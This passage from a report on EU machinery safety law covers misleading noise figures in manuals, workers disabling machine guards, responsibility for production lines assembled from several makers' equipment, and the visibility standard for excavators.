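The NOMAD reviewers read manuals but did not measure machines. Heisterkamp and colleagues, at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, later measured noise from garden equipment, which must carry a noise label and in some cases meet a limit under a separate directive on outdoor noise. All ten motor hoes they tested were labelled at the limit of 93 dB(A), and seven exceeded it. Among 20 leaf blowers, they found two pairs in which the louder machine had the lower figure on its label. This can happen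 without any false declaration, because the label includes a margin for uncertainty and manufacturers choose very different margins.

Noise figures can be unreliable even when the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, reviewed a small sample of these standards and found that the figures they produce may be neither comparable between machines nor representative of real use. For example, some power tools make most of their noise through the material they work on, and a test that takes too little account of this can make one tool seem quieter than another when a worker would hear no difference. The manufacturer must then add a warning about the remaining risk, but a manufacturer who has followed the standard may not realise that a warning is needed.

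Printing machinery shows that a good standard can produce useful figures. Brereton and Patel (2015), in *Noise risk as described in instructions for printing machinery supplied in Europe*, compared 15 manuals with noise levels measured at British printing works. In 11 cases the declared figures were a credible guide to the noise in use. They attribute this to a standard that requires realistic operating conditions. None of the 15 manuals stated the uncertainty of its figures, which the 2006 directive requires, so even those with credible figures fell short of the law.

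In the other four cases, the noise in use was between 4 and 15 decibels higher than declared, but the manufacturer was not always at fault. A machine for cutting paper into sheets had a declared level of 78 dB(A) but exposed its operators to between 87 and 89 dB(A). Several of its panels were broken or missing. At other sites, workers had propped open the doors of noise enclosures.

Printing remained noisy despite better manuals. In HSE's *Control of noise risk in the printing industry*, 93% of the workers studied had estimated noise exposures above the lower action value. Accurate figures help an employer see the problem, but someone still has to reduce the noise, for example by buying a quieter press or closing the enclosure door.

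### Guides without much enforcement

In 2012 the group through which national market surveillance authorities cooperate on machinery set up a NOMAD task force, which mainly produced guides. The task force's *Guide for manufacturers*, which the group endorsed in May 2015, explains in six languages how to report noise in manuals and sales literature. A two-page leaflet for buyers followed.

The task force also helped with a joint campaign on chain-saws, for which authorities sent it the manuals of 66 models. Bengtsson Ryberg and colleagues report that none of the manuals fully met the noise requirements, although about 70% gave a noise level at the operator's position that made the danger clear. For 80% of the saws, it was unclear how the manufacturer had determined the sound power level. The law was part of the problem, because the outdoor noise directive requires an obsolete test in which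 a person cuts wood, while the current machinery standard uses a rig with a simulated load.

In January 2020 the task force said it was "not clear if, or how" its work had improved manuals or led to quieter machines. It had found little evidence of enforcement. Participants at a workshop in Madrid in June 2019 had complained that nobody seemed to have followed up the worst performers from the original survey.

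The results of a later check were no better. In *Report on the NOMAD pre-market surveillance exercise*, Heisterkamp, Holmberg and colleagues (2024) examined 85 pieces of sales literature and 45 manuals from five member states. By then the manufacturers' guide had been available for about eight years. *Noise information in sales literature of machinery* (2024), a conference paper on the same exercise, reports faults in the sales literature similar to those in the first survey. Some brochures had no noise information, some lacked required figures, and some confused emission with exposure.

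The later sample was much smaller and consisted mostly of brochures, so it does not prove that the guides achieved nothing. Nobody seems to have repeated the full survey by 2025, when specialists were still citing the original 80%. But there is no good evidence of improvement either, and there are reasons not to expect much from guidance alone.

Châtillon and Szyszko offered two likely causes for the missing information. Manufacturers might not know the rules or how to measure noise, or they might not care, because better manuals won them no customers and they did not fear enforcement. A guide can help only those who lack the knowledge. Two members of the task force later wrote an article, *Noise emission information*, for KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation. They said the survey had shown that many failures came from ignorance of the law. That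 seems too confident, since the survey examined the manuals and not why information was missing from them.

Cost may be another cause. In *LPSCAN*, Heisterkamp, Wittstock and Brosig (2025) needed 21 microphone positions to measure the noise from a test machine about the size of a large cupboard, and 18 more when it had an opening that let noise out on one side. They are developing a method that needs only one sound level meter, moved around the machine by hand. That could help small manufacturers a lot, but many manuals failed to use the right term for a figure or to name the test standard, and doing either costs almost nothing.

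Most of the authorities in the chain-saw campaign could challenge a manual that lacked noise information, but few had the expertise to challenge a doubtful figure. In the original survey, 39% of the manuals lacked the required figures altogether, so authorities could have pursued a large share of the failures just by reading the manuals.

### What buyers can demand

The task force, whose slogan is "Sell and Buy Quiet", has put much of its hope in customers. *Sell and Buy Quiet* (2021) describes the aim as real competition between manufacturers, so that market forces lead to quieter machines.

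Heisterkamp points out that an authority can hardly prove that a manufacturer has failed to reduce noise to the lowest level possible, because it would have to know what was technically achievable for that type of machine. A buyer only has to find a competing manufacturer with a quieter model. Buyers can also ask for more than the law requires, such as noise figures for the speed and material they will use.

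Employers who write noise figures into the purchase contract don't have to wait for an authority to act. NOMAD advises buyers to have the figures guaranteed, check them on delivery and consider a penalty clause in case the machine exceeds them. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, recommends that invitations to tender specify both the noise values and the measurement method.

According to Bengtsson Ryberg and colleagues, buyers of large, expensive printing presses obtained quieter machines, or barriers to contain the noise, by demanding suitable information when they invited tenders. But such buyers need to be determined and to understand noise well. They sometimes have to write their own specification and check whether the machine meets it.

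The remedy for ordinary equipment is partly circular, because manufacturers have little reason to supply reliable noise figures until buyers reward quiet machines, which buyers cannot do without those figures. Even reliable figures need careful interpretation. In a small sample of chain-saws, the noisiest and quietest differed by about 21 decibels, but only a buyer with no particular performance requirements could choose from that whole range. The difference between tools that can do the same job may be negligible.

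Many employers are not looking for quieter machines anyway, because hearing loss usually develops over years and earmuffs are cheap. But earmuffs are unreliable. Bengtsson Ryberg and colleagues cite British research in which only 60% of the workers who relied on hearing protection got any protection from it.

Demand is therefore most promising where a purchase is large enough to justify negotiating and hiring an acoustics consultant. A bakery buying one dough mixer will do neither, so it needs reliable noise figures in the brochure. The cheapest first step is probably for authorities to act against manufacturers that print no figures.

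## Machine guards that workers disable

A manufacturer is clearly at fault when its manual has no noise figures, but responsibility is harder to assign when workers disable a guard. The manufacturer can say that it supplied a guard and the employer let staff disable it. The employer can reply that nobody could set up the machine or clear a blockage with the guard in place. The same argument could arise if a company removes the safeguards from another company's general-purpose AI model.

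When workers disable a guard, the manufacturer and the employer may both be partly to blame. The Machinery Directive requires manufacturers to fit guards that are not easy to bypass, but the employer must protect its workers whatever mistakes the manufacturer made. How to divide the blame depends largely on why the workers disabled the guard.

### Why workers do it

The most detailed evidence comes from *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), a study of German metalworking companies by HVBG, an accident insurers' federation that is now part of DGUV. In 2004, when the insurers' inspectors found, or heard from staff about, a machine with a disabled guard or other safety device, they filled in a long questionnaire about it, ideally with the operator. They did this for 202 machines but completed only about a third of the questionnaires on the spot, so some answers about operators'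 motives may be the inspectors' own assessments.

Many of the machines were computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal behind a door. The door keeps hands out and contains flying metal, and an interlock stops the machine when someone opens it. This suits normal production. But to set up a new job, operators have to line up the tool and workpiece and watch the first movements closely, and they may not see enough with the door shut.

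According to DGUV, 30 to 40% of the machines that staff had tampered with for setting or automatic running offered no safe way to do that work. *Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, an article by Apfeld, one of the study's researchers, goes further and says that most of the tampered machines had no safe solution for manual work. Where a safe method existed, it often had drawbacks, chiefly a poor view of the work and a slower pace.

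HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, a British study of computer-controlled machine tools, supports the German findings on which tasks lead workers to disable guards. Operators commonly disabled interlocks for setting, for proving (trying out a new program), for clearing away metal shavings and for smoothing rough edges. Managers, supervisors and operators all regarded this as normal. The study was small, and HSE warns that its findings may not hold for British engineering in general, so it is a poor guide to how often workers disable interlocks.

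Necessity is only part of the explanation. In a short questionnaire, the German researchers also asked 940 people, mostly inspectors and company safety specialists, why people tamper with safeguards. Of the 1,605 reasons they gave, 43% concerned time: working faster, producing more or coping with pressure. Another 15% concerned convenience, 11% the poor design of the machine or its safeguards, and about 11% ignorance or underestimation of the danger.

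In more than two thirds of the cases that inspectors examined, staff who had disabled a safeguard for a particular task did not restore it for automatic running. A guard disabled for ten minutes of setting can therefore stay disabled through weeks of production, including when colleagues on the next shift are using the machine. About 5% of the operators did not know that they were working at a machine with a disabled safeguard.

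Those who did know were rarely worried. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), operators rated the added danger at 2.5 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. The researchers' explanation is that people who do something risky many times without injury come to think of it as safe. Accidents had already happened at about 27 of the machines, and near misses at another 13, though tampering may not have caused all of them.

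The company tolerated the tampering in almost 60% of the cases, and 14% of operators said it was expected of them. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's maintenance or installation staff had shown the customer how to disable the safeguard, and ten machines had arrived with the means to do it.

The problem also affected newer machines. Machinery law became binding on new machines in 1995, and 58% of the machines whose age was known dated from that year or later. In a press release about the study, DGUV quoted the project leader as saying that the "great majority" of the machines were recent and had the CE marking. This is an exaggeration, because the study recorded the marking on 109 of the 202 machines, which is a large majority only if one excludes the 51 for which nobody noted the markings. Since inspectors described only machines with disabled safeguards, the study cannot show whether new machines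 are more or less prone to tampering than old ones. It does show that a CE marking does not guarantee that people can do all the necessary work with the guards in place.

### What the 37% figure measures

The study is best known for the figure of 37%, which sources describe in two ways. The press release says at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines are affected. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), which Apfeld wrote, says 37% of protective devices are affected.

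Respondents to the questionnaire estimated separately what percentage of the protective devices on machines were permanently tampered with and what percentage were temporarily tampered with. The average estimates in DGUV's annex were 14.1% and 22.7%, which add up to about 37% of devices.

The difference matters because a machine can have several guards. Suppose a workshop has ten machines with four guards each, and workers have disabled 15 of the 40 guards, or 37.5%. Those 15 guards could be on as few as four machines or spread over all ten.

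The 37% is also an average of estimates. Nobody counted guards in a sample of factories, because the researchers judged a full count too expensive. The estimates varied widely, and for permanent tampering the standard deviation was as large as the average. Inspectors' estimates add up to 38% and company safety specialists' to 32%. The specialists know their own workplaces better, but they may have reason to play down a problem they are supposed to prevent.

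### The later survey

Between late 2019 and summer 2022, 839 people, most of them safety specialists, completed an online survey by DGUV's institute for occupational safety. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, they estimated on average that safeguards were temporarily disabled on 17.2% of machines and permanently disabled on 10%, or 27.2% in total.

It is tempting to read a fall from 37% to 27% as progress, but the surveys measured different things.

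| | 2006 study | 2019–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of | protective devices | machines |
| Sectors | metalworking | all |
| Respondents | 940, mostly reached through training centres | 839, reached through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media |
| Temporary tampering | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Permanent tampering | 14.1% | 10% |

In the later survey, respondents from wood and metal companies estimated that 39.6% of machines were affected. Reading the earlier 37% as a share of machines and concluding that nothing had improved would be as unsound as the optimistic reading. The only direct evidence on the trend comes from respondents' impressions, with 57% thinking that tampering had declined over the previous ten years and 18.5% thinking that it had increased. These impressions have some value, but many respondents were judging the results of their own work. Together, the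 surveys support the conclusion that tampering was common in both periods.

The number of injuries is even less certain. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, presents about 10,000 injuries a year as a finding of the later survey. But DGUV's report on the survey contains no such figure, and Unfallkasse Berlin's *SiBe-Report* (2023), an accident insurer's newsletter, attributes the figure only to "estimates". The figure is also much older than the survey, as Apfeld's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) already gave 10,000 accidents and eight deaths for 2008.

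The figure of 10,000 is probably based on another opinion from the 2006 study, whose respondents thought tampering caused about a quarter of machine accidents. German accident statistics did not record tampering as a cause, so there was no count to check their estimate against. Thousands of injuries a year is plausible for a practice this common, but the figure should not be treated as a measurement.

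In the later survey, half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a disabled safeguard. In companies where this had happened, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected by tampering, compared with 23% in companies where superiors had not known. For permanent tampering, the figures were 10.9% and 5.7%. Accidents from tampering were also about twice as common where superiors had known, at 36.8% compared with 17.9%.

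DGUV concludes that managers have an immense influence on tampering. They probably have some, since a worker who sees the boss walk past a disabled guard will assume it is acceptable. But the survey asked whether a superior knew about the tampering, and DGUV treats knowing as tolerating, so a manager who found a disabled guard and had it restored might count as tolerant. Causation may also run the other way, because managers are more likely to notice tampering where it is common. Company size may account for part of the difference too, since respondents from companies with fewer than 50 employees reported both more tampering and more managers who knew about it.

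### What manufacturers can do

Apfeld argues that if a guard gets in the way of the work, a designer can foresee that somebody will disable it. Tampering is then reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the manufacturer must take into account in the risk assessment. He says a machine should not have the CE marking if it lacks an operating mode that its normal work requires. This is a strong reading of the law, and a fair one where the work is otherwise impossible, but it is less clear what a manufacturer owes to a worker who disables a guard only to save thirty seconds. Apfeld noted that no court had yet worked out where foreseeable misuse ends and the responsibility of employers and workers begins.

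The European standard for interlocks, EN 1088, already required designers to make them hard to bypass. After the 2006 study, standards writers added more kinds of foreseeable tampering for designers to consider, and they used the study again when they revised the standard as EN ISO 14119.

Making a safeguard harder to disable is only the second-best remedy, though. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) advises manufacturers first to remove workers' incentive to disable a safeguard, and to use the obstacles described in EN ISO 14119 where some incentive remains. If nobody can set up a machine with its guard closed, making the guard very hard to disable leaves the worker with the same problem and a stronger reason to find a way round the guard.

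DGUV's institute has developed a method, also available as a web application, for assessing the incentive to disable a safeguard at the design stage. The designer lists every task people will do on the machine, including setting, cleaning and fault-finding, and assesses whether disabling the safeguard would bring an advantage in each one. If it would, the designer changes the safeguard or the way of working and repeats the assessment. DGUV recommends involving a future operator, who will know which tasks are missing from the list.

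The designer of the dough mixer might find that bakers need to turn the arm to clean behind it, but opening the cover cuts the motor. Bakers would then have a reason to disable the switch on the cover, and they would probably leave it disabled.

The usual solution is a special operating mode that a worker selects to work with the guard open. In this mode, the machine moves slowly and only while the worker holds down a control, and it stops at once when the worker lets go. Apfeld points out that the necessary components have long been on the market, so manufacturers can rarely claim that such a mode is technically impossible.

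Special modes can also reduce protection. The 2006 study discussed a mode for watching the machine at work whose only technical safeguards would be a slight reduction in speed and an emergency stop. This may be safer than a permanently disabled door, since normal protection returns when the worker switches back, but the worker is still close to a dangerous machine while the mode is on.

Another option is a safeguard that workers don't notice until it is needed, such as a light curtain, which stops the machine when someone reaches through a beam. In the later survey, 15% of respondents said that people often or permanently disabled devices of this kind, including light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive mats, compared with 45% for movable guards such as doors. But a light curtain cannot block metal flying out of the machine, and some employers find sensors too expensive for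 the size of the hazard.

### What employers can do

Employers have the most influence before they buy a machine. DGUV advises them to write a specification that covers all the work they will do on it, including setting, changing workpieces, cleaning and finding faults. The manufacturer then knows which modes to provide. DGUV also advises employers to let operators and safety specialists examine the offers. Without these steps, Apfeld warns, a company may commit itself to twenty or thirty years of tampering when it buys the machine.

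Many companies do not take this advice. In more than half of the cases in the 2006 study, the buyer had not considered the wishes of operators or maintenance staff. In the later survey, 65% of respondents from large companies said their company considered tampering when buying machines, compared with 34% of those from companies with fewer than 50 employees. A small company also has less power to insist on a special mode, just as the bakery cannot negotiate over noise.

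If a machine in use has a disabled safeguard, the employer must restore it immediately. Restoring it alone leaves workers with the same reason to disable it again, so DGUV recommends then finding out why they did, without looking for someone to punish. The remedy may be to add a missing operating mode. In DGUV's view, this is not usually a substantial modification if it lowers the risk, so it would not usually make the employer the manufacturer.

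Supervision is still necessary, partly because new modes and better guards will take years to reach every workshop. DGUV recommends regular spot checks and a clear statement from management that it does not accept tampering. Two thirds of the respondents in the later survey considered such a commitment especially effective, though the survey did not test whether it was. The statement is unlikely to achieve much if management sets production targets that workers can meet only with the guard open.

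Managers can also be sentenced to prison. DGUV describes a fatal accident at a German glass-grinding machine from which someone had removed a light barrier. A court gave the company's management a prison sentence and a fine for tolerating the tampering. It also fined staff in maintenance and production management. Such a case gives employers a good reason to check their guards, but it does not improve the next machine of the same type.

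That requires the manufacturer to hear about the problem. DGUV describes a vicious circle in which a company disables an awkward guard, nobody gets hurt, nobody complains, and the manufacturer sees no reason to change the design. In nearly a third of the cases in the 2006 study, the company did not complain to suppliers about safety defects in its machines' design. An employer that has tolerated tampering may well prefer not to document it.

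Service technicians could break the circle, because they visit many customers and see how people actually use the machines. DGUV wants technicians who find a disabled safeguard to restore it if possible, record it in their report and inform the employer and the manufacturer. But 21% of respondents in the later survey had seen manufacturers' own staff disable safeguards while installing or servicing a machine.

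## Production lines assembled from several makers' equipment

When a factory links machines from several makers, a hazard can arise between two of them, where neither maker had reason to fit a guard. This differs from the case of a disabled guard, where someone had at least included a guard in the design.

Suppose a factory that makes steel brackets buys a conveyor, a robot arm and a press from three makers. The conveyor brings flat pieces of steel, and the robot lifts each piece into the press, which bends it. All three makers have done their work properly, and the factory's own staff connect the units.

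### Hazards that appear only on the line

A worker sees a crooked piece on a conveyor belt and presses the conveyor's emergency stop. The belt stops, but the robot that collects the pieces keeps moving, because the conveyor's maker didn't know about the robot and connected the button only to the conveyor's motor. The worker leans over the belt to straighten the piece just as the robot's arm swings across to collect it.

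The essential requirements cover this hazard by requiring that, when machines are to work together, their stop controls, including emergency stops, can stop all related equipment that could be dangerous if it kept running. The conveyor's maker cannot arrange that for a robot it doesn't know about. At most, it can provide a connection through which its stop button could stop other machines.

Combining the machines can create other hazards. The factory decides where to bolt the robot down, and may leave a gap between the arm and the press where someone could be crushed. The press's guard needs an opening for the robot, and a person can reach through it. A technician clearing a jam may push a piece past a sensor and trigger the robot to fetch the next one.

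The European Commission gives hazards like these as the reason machinery law covers whole lines. A line's safety depends on the design of each unit, whether the units suit one another, and what happens where they meet.

### A robot arm without a job

The conveyor and the press can each do a specific job, so they are complete machines and arrive with the CE marking and a declaration of conformity. The robot arm has no gripper yet and could still be fitted to weld or paint instead. According to the European Commission, industrial robots are usually partly completed machinery for this reason. A robot is a complete machine only if it has a tool on its arm and a control system that together let it perform a specific application by itself.

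Machinery law does not generally cover separate components such as ball bearings, seals and hydraulic cylinders. A machine that can do its job and lacks only its guards does not count as partly completed either. It is non-compliant, and nobody may sell it in the EU. The press maker therefore cannot leave off the guards because the factory will build the press into a line.

The robot arm comes with assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation instead of a declaration of conformity. It carries no CE marking under machinery law, though it may have one under another law, such as the rules on radio equipment. In the declaration of incorporation, the maker lists the essential requirements that the robot already meets. The maker can declare that the arm is strong enough and the wiring safe, but not that people are out of the arm's reach, since that depends on the factory's fence. Under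 the Machinery Directive, the declaration must also state that nobody may put the robot into service until the finished machine conforms.

The Directive does not oblige makers of partly completed machinery to meet any of the essential requirements. They only have to declare which ones they have met, and the Commission advises buyers to read the declaration and the assembly instructions before buying. A factory that reads them only after buying may find it has to do much of the safety work itself.

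*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the new Machinery Regulation, closes most of this gap. Partly completed machinery must meet all the relevant essential requirements, except those that can be met only when it is built into the final machine. Its maker must also assess the risks and reduce them in the same order as any other manufacturer.

Disputes will still arise over which requirements must wait. For the emergency stop, a fair division would be for the robot's maker to provide an input that lets another machine's button stop the arm, and for the factory to connect it.

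### What the customer does not see

The factory does not need the robot's technical documentation, which may contain design details and software that the maker wants to keep from its customers. Under the European Union's new rules, the maker must keep this documentation for at least ten years and give it directly to the authorities if they make a reasoned request. The authorities can also ask for the source code if they need it to check compliance, but they must protect trade secrets.

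The Directive requires the maker to name, in the declaration of incorporation, someone in the EU who can put the documents together for the authorities. According to the European Commission, that person only passes on what the maker supplies and has no technical responsibility for the contents.

The factory compiles a separate file for the line. It contains the declarations for all three units, the robot's assembly instructions, the line's risk assessment and the design of everything that joins the units, such as guards and electronic connections. It also records any changes the factory made to the units.

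This arrangement protects the maker's secrets without hiding anything from the authorities, but the factory must assess a robot whose inner workings it cannot examine. The factory depends on the assembly instructions, which should include data on the reliability of the robot's safety controls. Manufacturers' record on noise figures gives little reason for confidence in this data. An authority could find a mismatch by comparing the two files, but it will probably ask for them only after something has gone wrong.

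### When linked machines count as one

Machinery law treats a group of linked machines as a single machine, called an assembly, if they are arranged and controlled so that they work as a whole for the same purpose. The European Commission breaks this down into three criteria, all of which the group must meet:

- The units carry out a common function, such as making a particular product.
- The operation of each unit directly affects the others, so that someone must assess the risks of the whole.
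- The units have a common control system.

The bracket line meets all three if one controller determines when the belt advances, the robot lifts and the press closes. A packing machine that takes finished brackets from a bin at the end of the hall works independently and is not part of the assembly. An entire factory is usually not one assembly either, even if a single production system controls all of it. The Commission allows companies to divide a plant, or a single line, into separate machines where there is no safety-related connection between the parts.

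The third criterion could encourage bad design. If the factory leaves the controls unconnected, so that stopping one unit has no effect on the others, it can argue that the line has no common control system and is not an assembly. The argument would help it little in this example, because the robot is partly completed machinery, and whoever builds it into a working machine must assess the hazards where it meets the other equipment. The argument would be stronger if all three units were complete machines. The factory would then still have its duties as an employer, but nobody would have to declare the whole line safe.

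### The employer as manufacturer

Whoever puts an assembly together is its manufacturer. This can be the maker of one of the units, a contractor or the user. In the example, the factory's staff linked the units, so the factory is the manufacturer of the line as well as the employer of the people who work on it.

It must therefore take all the usual steps for the line as a whole, from doing a risk assessment that covers whatever the three makers' declarations leave out to fixing a plate with the CE marking. The line needs its own marking because those on the conveyor and the press apply only to those two machines.

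The factory must do all this before it starts production. The European Commission allows test runs before then, under the manufacturer's full control, but warns companies not to use "testing" to begin production early. Worker protection law applies even during the tests.

The factory does not have to redo the three makers' design work. HSE's *In situ manufacture or assembly of work equipment and plant*, which covers the equivalent British rules, limits the factory's responsibility for the individual units to checking that each came with the right declaration, markings and adequate instructions, and has no obvious defects such as missing guards. This division is reasonable because the factory knows how the units fit together and each maker knows its own unit. But a factory that has only bought finished machines may have nobody who can assess a control system, and may not realise that it needs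 someone.

### Later changes to the line

Under the Directive, it was often unclear when a change to an existing line created a new machine. According to European Commission guidance, a paper mill that added a partly completed reel changer to the end of its line, without affecting the main parts, had to assess only the new unit, its connection to the line and any changes made to fit it. But if a change substantially affected the operation or safety of the whole line, the result could be a new assembly, and every unit in it, however old, then had to comply with the Directive.

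This difference could be very expensive, but the Commission said it was "not possible to give precise criteria" for deciding each case. It advised companies in doubt to ask their national authorities, who might not agree with those in other countries.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, replaces this guidance with a definition. It keeps the basic structure of essential requirements, harmonised standards and CE marking, but it binds companies directly, without national implementing laws, which leaves member states less room to differ. It also covers digital risks more fully. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software against tampering, and software sold separately to perform a safety function counts as a safety component. Six categories of product will always need an independent assessor, including vehicle lifts like those in the AGM case and certain safety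 systems that use machine learning.

The European Union defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change, made after a machine is on the market or in service, that meets all of these conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

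Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations and must carry out a new conformity assessment. A private person who modifies a machine for their own use is exempt. According to the preamble, repairs and maintenance that do not affect compliance are not substantial modifications, and companies do not have to repeat tests on the parts of a line that a modification does not affect.

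### A new control program

Suppose the factory builds its line in 2027 and loads a new control program two years later. If the program only lets the robot pick up a differently shaped piece, and speed, weight and reach stay the same, it probably adds no risk and is not a substantial modification.

A program that makes the robot faster is harder to classify. Suppose a light curtain 0.9 metres from the arm's reach stops the robot when someone walks through the beam. With the old program, the arm stops in 0.5 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the arm stops before they reach it. With the new program, the arm takes 0.8 seconds to stop and the person covers almost 1.3 metres, so they can walk into a moving arm even though the light curtain hasn't changed.

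The factory could move the curtain back to 1.4 metres. This adds no new device and may require no change to the safety control system, in which case the modification does not seem substantial. But if a gangway leaves no room for this, the factory may instead have to add a scanner that slows the robot when someone approaches. The safety control system must then respond to the scanner, so the modification probably is substantial.

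Two factories could therefore load the same program and create the same danger, but have different legal duties because one has more floor space. The definition is clearer than the old guidance, but it depends as much on the protection a change requires as on the risk it creates. A company cannot escape the definition by leaving that protection out.

As the manufacturer of the line, the factory could have avoided the problem by including the faster program in its original risk assessment and putting the light curtain further away. The later upload would then have been a change that the manufacturer foresaw. This gives manufacturers a useful incentive to plan for changes, since it is usually easier to allow for a change while designing a line than to add protection afterwards.

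The definition matters more to an employer that bought its line ready-made from a contractor, because one unplanned upload could turn that employer from a user into a manufacturer. Similarly, a company may take on new duties by modifying another company's AI model.

Software changes are easy to overlook because the line looks the same afterwards. The European Union therefore requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their software and to keep a log of new versions of safety software for five years. An authority could use these records to find out which version was running on the day of an accident.

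### When nobody takes responsibility for the line

The company that links the units is often called the integrator, but there may not be an obvious one. Suppose the factory's purchasing department orders the three units, an electrical contractor connects them and a freelance programmer writes the control program. Each does what the factory asked, but nobody assesses the line as a whole, and the conveyor's emergency stop still doesn't stop the robot.

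The European Commission says one person must take responsibility for the whole assembly, but this does not settle who that is if nobody volunteers. HSE gives a more practical test in its advice on powered gates, which installers often assemble on site from different suppliers' parts. The manufacturer is whoever coordinates or carries out the work. This is normally the installer, but it can be a main contractor who coordinates others, or an owner who designs the system and hires someone to assemble it. By this test, the factory is the manufacturer of the bracket line, because it chose the units and divided the work among the contractors.

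The Commission explains that the Directive's fallback rule for machines without a manufacturer deals mainly with imports. But the rule applies to whoever first puts a machine into service, so it is broad enough to cover a factory that starts up a production line nobody has declared safe.

The new Regulation's definition of a manufacturer omits this general fallback. It covers companies that market a product under their own name, whether they make it or have it made, and companies that make a product and put it into service for their own use. A factory that hired several contractors might argue that it did not make the line, and each contractor might argue that it never marketed one. An authority would probably reject the factory's argument because the factory coordinated the work, but the old wording would have made that argument easier to reject.

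The factory remains responsible to its workers as their employer, but it is hard to notice before an accident that no one has acted as integrator. The conveyor and the press have their CE markings and the robot has its declaration of incorporation, so an inspector who checks each unit will find the paperwork in order. The only visible sign may be that the line as a whole has no plate.

HSE reports that unsafe powered gates have caused serious and fatal injuries, but it does not attribute those injuries to confusion over who the manufacturer was. The cases show how severe the harm from machines assembled on site can be, but they do not establish how often a missing integrator is the cause.

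The factory can prevent the confusion by naming the line's manufacturer in its contracts before it orders the units. If it wants a contractor to take the role, the contract should require that contractor to assess the whole line and sign the declaration of conformity. If no contractor will agree, the factory should assume the role is its own and budget for the expertise it needs.

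## Excavators whose drivers could not see the danger zone

An excavator usually comes complete from one manufacturer, so it is clear who must make it safe. But that manufacturer can fully comply with a harmonised standard and still sell a machine whose driver cannot see a person working beside it. Because other manufacturers can follow the same standard, every make of excavator can have the same blind spot and still carry the CE marking.

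The standard in this case was EN 474-1, which sets general safety requirements for earth-moving machinery such as excavators, loaders and dumpers. One person sent the European Parliament two petitions about fatal workplace accidents in Germany involving such machines, and blamed the accidents on poor visibility from the driver's seat. The manufacturers had designed the machines according to EN 474-1.

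The Commission then examined the standard with representatives of the member states. It concluded in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/27* (2015) that the driver of a machine built to the standard could not see enough to work without risk to themselves or others. It did not say how many people had died in Germany, or whether a better view would have saved them.

The standard fell short of two essential requirements, one on the driver's view of the danger zones when starting the machine and the other on the view while driving and working. Both failures came from clause 5.8.1, which relied on ISO 5006, an international standard for testing an operator's field of view. CECE's *Formal objection against EN 474-1 referring ISO 5006* (2016), a position paper by the association of European construction equipment manufacturers, explains that part of the test checks whether the driver can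 see an object 1.5 metres high that stands one metre from the machine's outline. Most adults are taller than that when standing but shorter when kneeling, for example to join two pipes.

Suppose the driver's eyes are 2.5 metres above the ground and 2 metres in from the side of the machine. The test object is 1.5 metres high and stands 1 metre out from that side, and the driver can just see its top over the bodywork. The line of sight drops 1 metre over the 3 horizontal metres between the driver's eyes and the object, so it reaches a height of 1 metre at a point 2.5 metres out from the machine. The machine passes this part of the test, but the driver cannot see a worker at all if they kneel closer than that with their head a metre above the ground.

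### How a formal objection works

An authority that finds a dangerous excavator can take a safeguard action against that model. A formal objection challenges the standard instead, so it affects every manufacturer that relies on that standard. Under the Machinery Directive, only a member state or the Commission can raise a formal objection. A trade union or a bereaved family must persuade one of them to do so, and in this case petitions to Parliament led to an objection.

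Whoever objects to a standard must explain which essential requirements it does not meet. A committee of member states' representatives gives an opinion, and the Commission then decides whether to keep the standard's reference in the Official Journal, restrict it or withdraw it. The objection to EN 474-1 had majority support in both the Commission's machinery working group and its Committee on Standards, according to KANBrief's *Earthmoving machinery* (2014).

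The Commission chose to restrict the standard. From 28 January 2015, a warning in the Official Journal stated that following clause 5.8.1 no longer gave a presumption of conformity with the two visibility requirements. The rest of the standard kept its legal effect.

Until then, a manufacturer could cite the clause to answer any question about visibility. Now it had to assess the driver's view directly against the essential requirements, consider what was technically achievable, and add mirrors or cameras where appropriate. KANBrief adds that the manufacturer had to record its risk assessment and the measures it had taken in its technical documentation. It could still do all this itself, because excavators are not on the Directive's list of higher-risk machines.

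The warning did not apply retroactively, so excavators sold before it kept their presumption of conformity, even though their drivers had no better view than drivers of identical machines sold later.

### The authorities' five demands

National market surveillance authorities cooperate through an Administrative Cooperation Group, known as AdCo, where they discuss problem products and agree on common positions. The AdCo for machinery is the group that set up the NOMAD task force on noise. At the beginning of 2014, a year before the warning, it called on the standards bodies to revise ISO 5006 as soon as possible. The bodies were CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and ISO, its international counterpart. The authorities made five demands:

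1. Direct visibility must take priority over mirrors and cameras.
2. The test body must be 1.0 metre high instead of 1.5 metres, to improve the view close to the machine.
3. Mirrors and monitors must be in front of the driver, including those that show what is behind the machine.
4. Moving parts, such as an excavator's arm, must not block the driver's view of these aids.
5. The driver must not have to look into one mirror to see another.

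The second demand would have helped the kneeling worker most. A driver who can see the top of a 1-metre object one metre from the machine can also see the kneeling worker's head at that distance. Someone lying in a trench or bending low could still be out of sight.

KANBrief presents the lower test body as a firm demand, but in their original wording, which CECE reprinted, the authorities asked for it only "where necessary". CECE told its members that this height was not technically feasible for every machine and that they should consider how close they could get to it.

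The ISO committee accepted the five points, and KANBrief gave the end of 2015 as the expected date for the amended standard. It was still a draft in March 2016, so manufacturers spent at least the first year of the restriction without a revised international test, although they had the authorities' list.

### Whether the machines were unsafe

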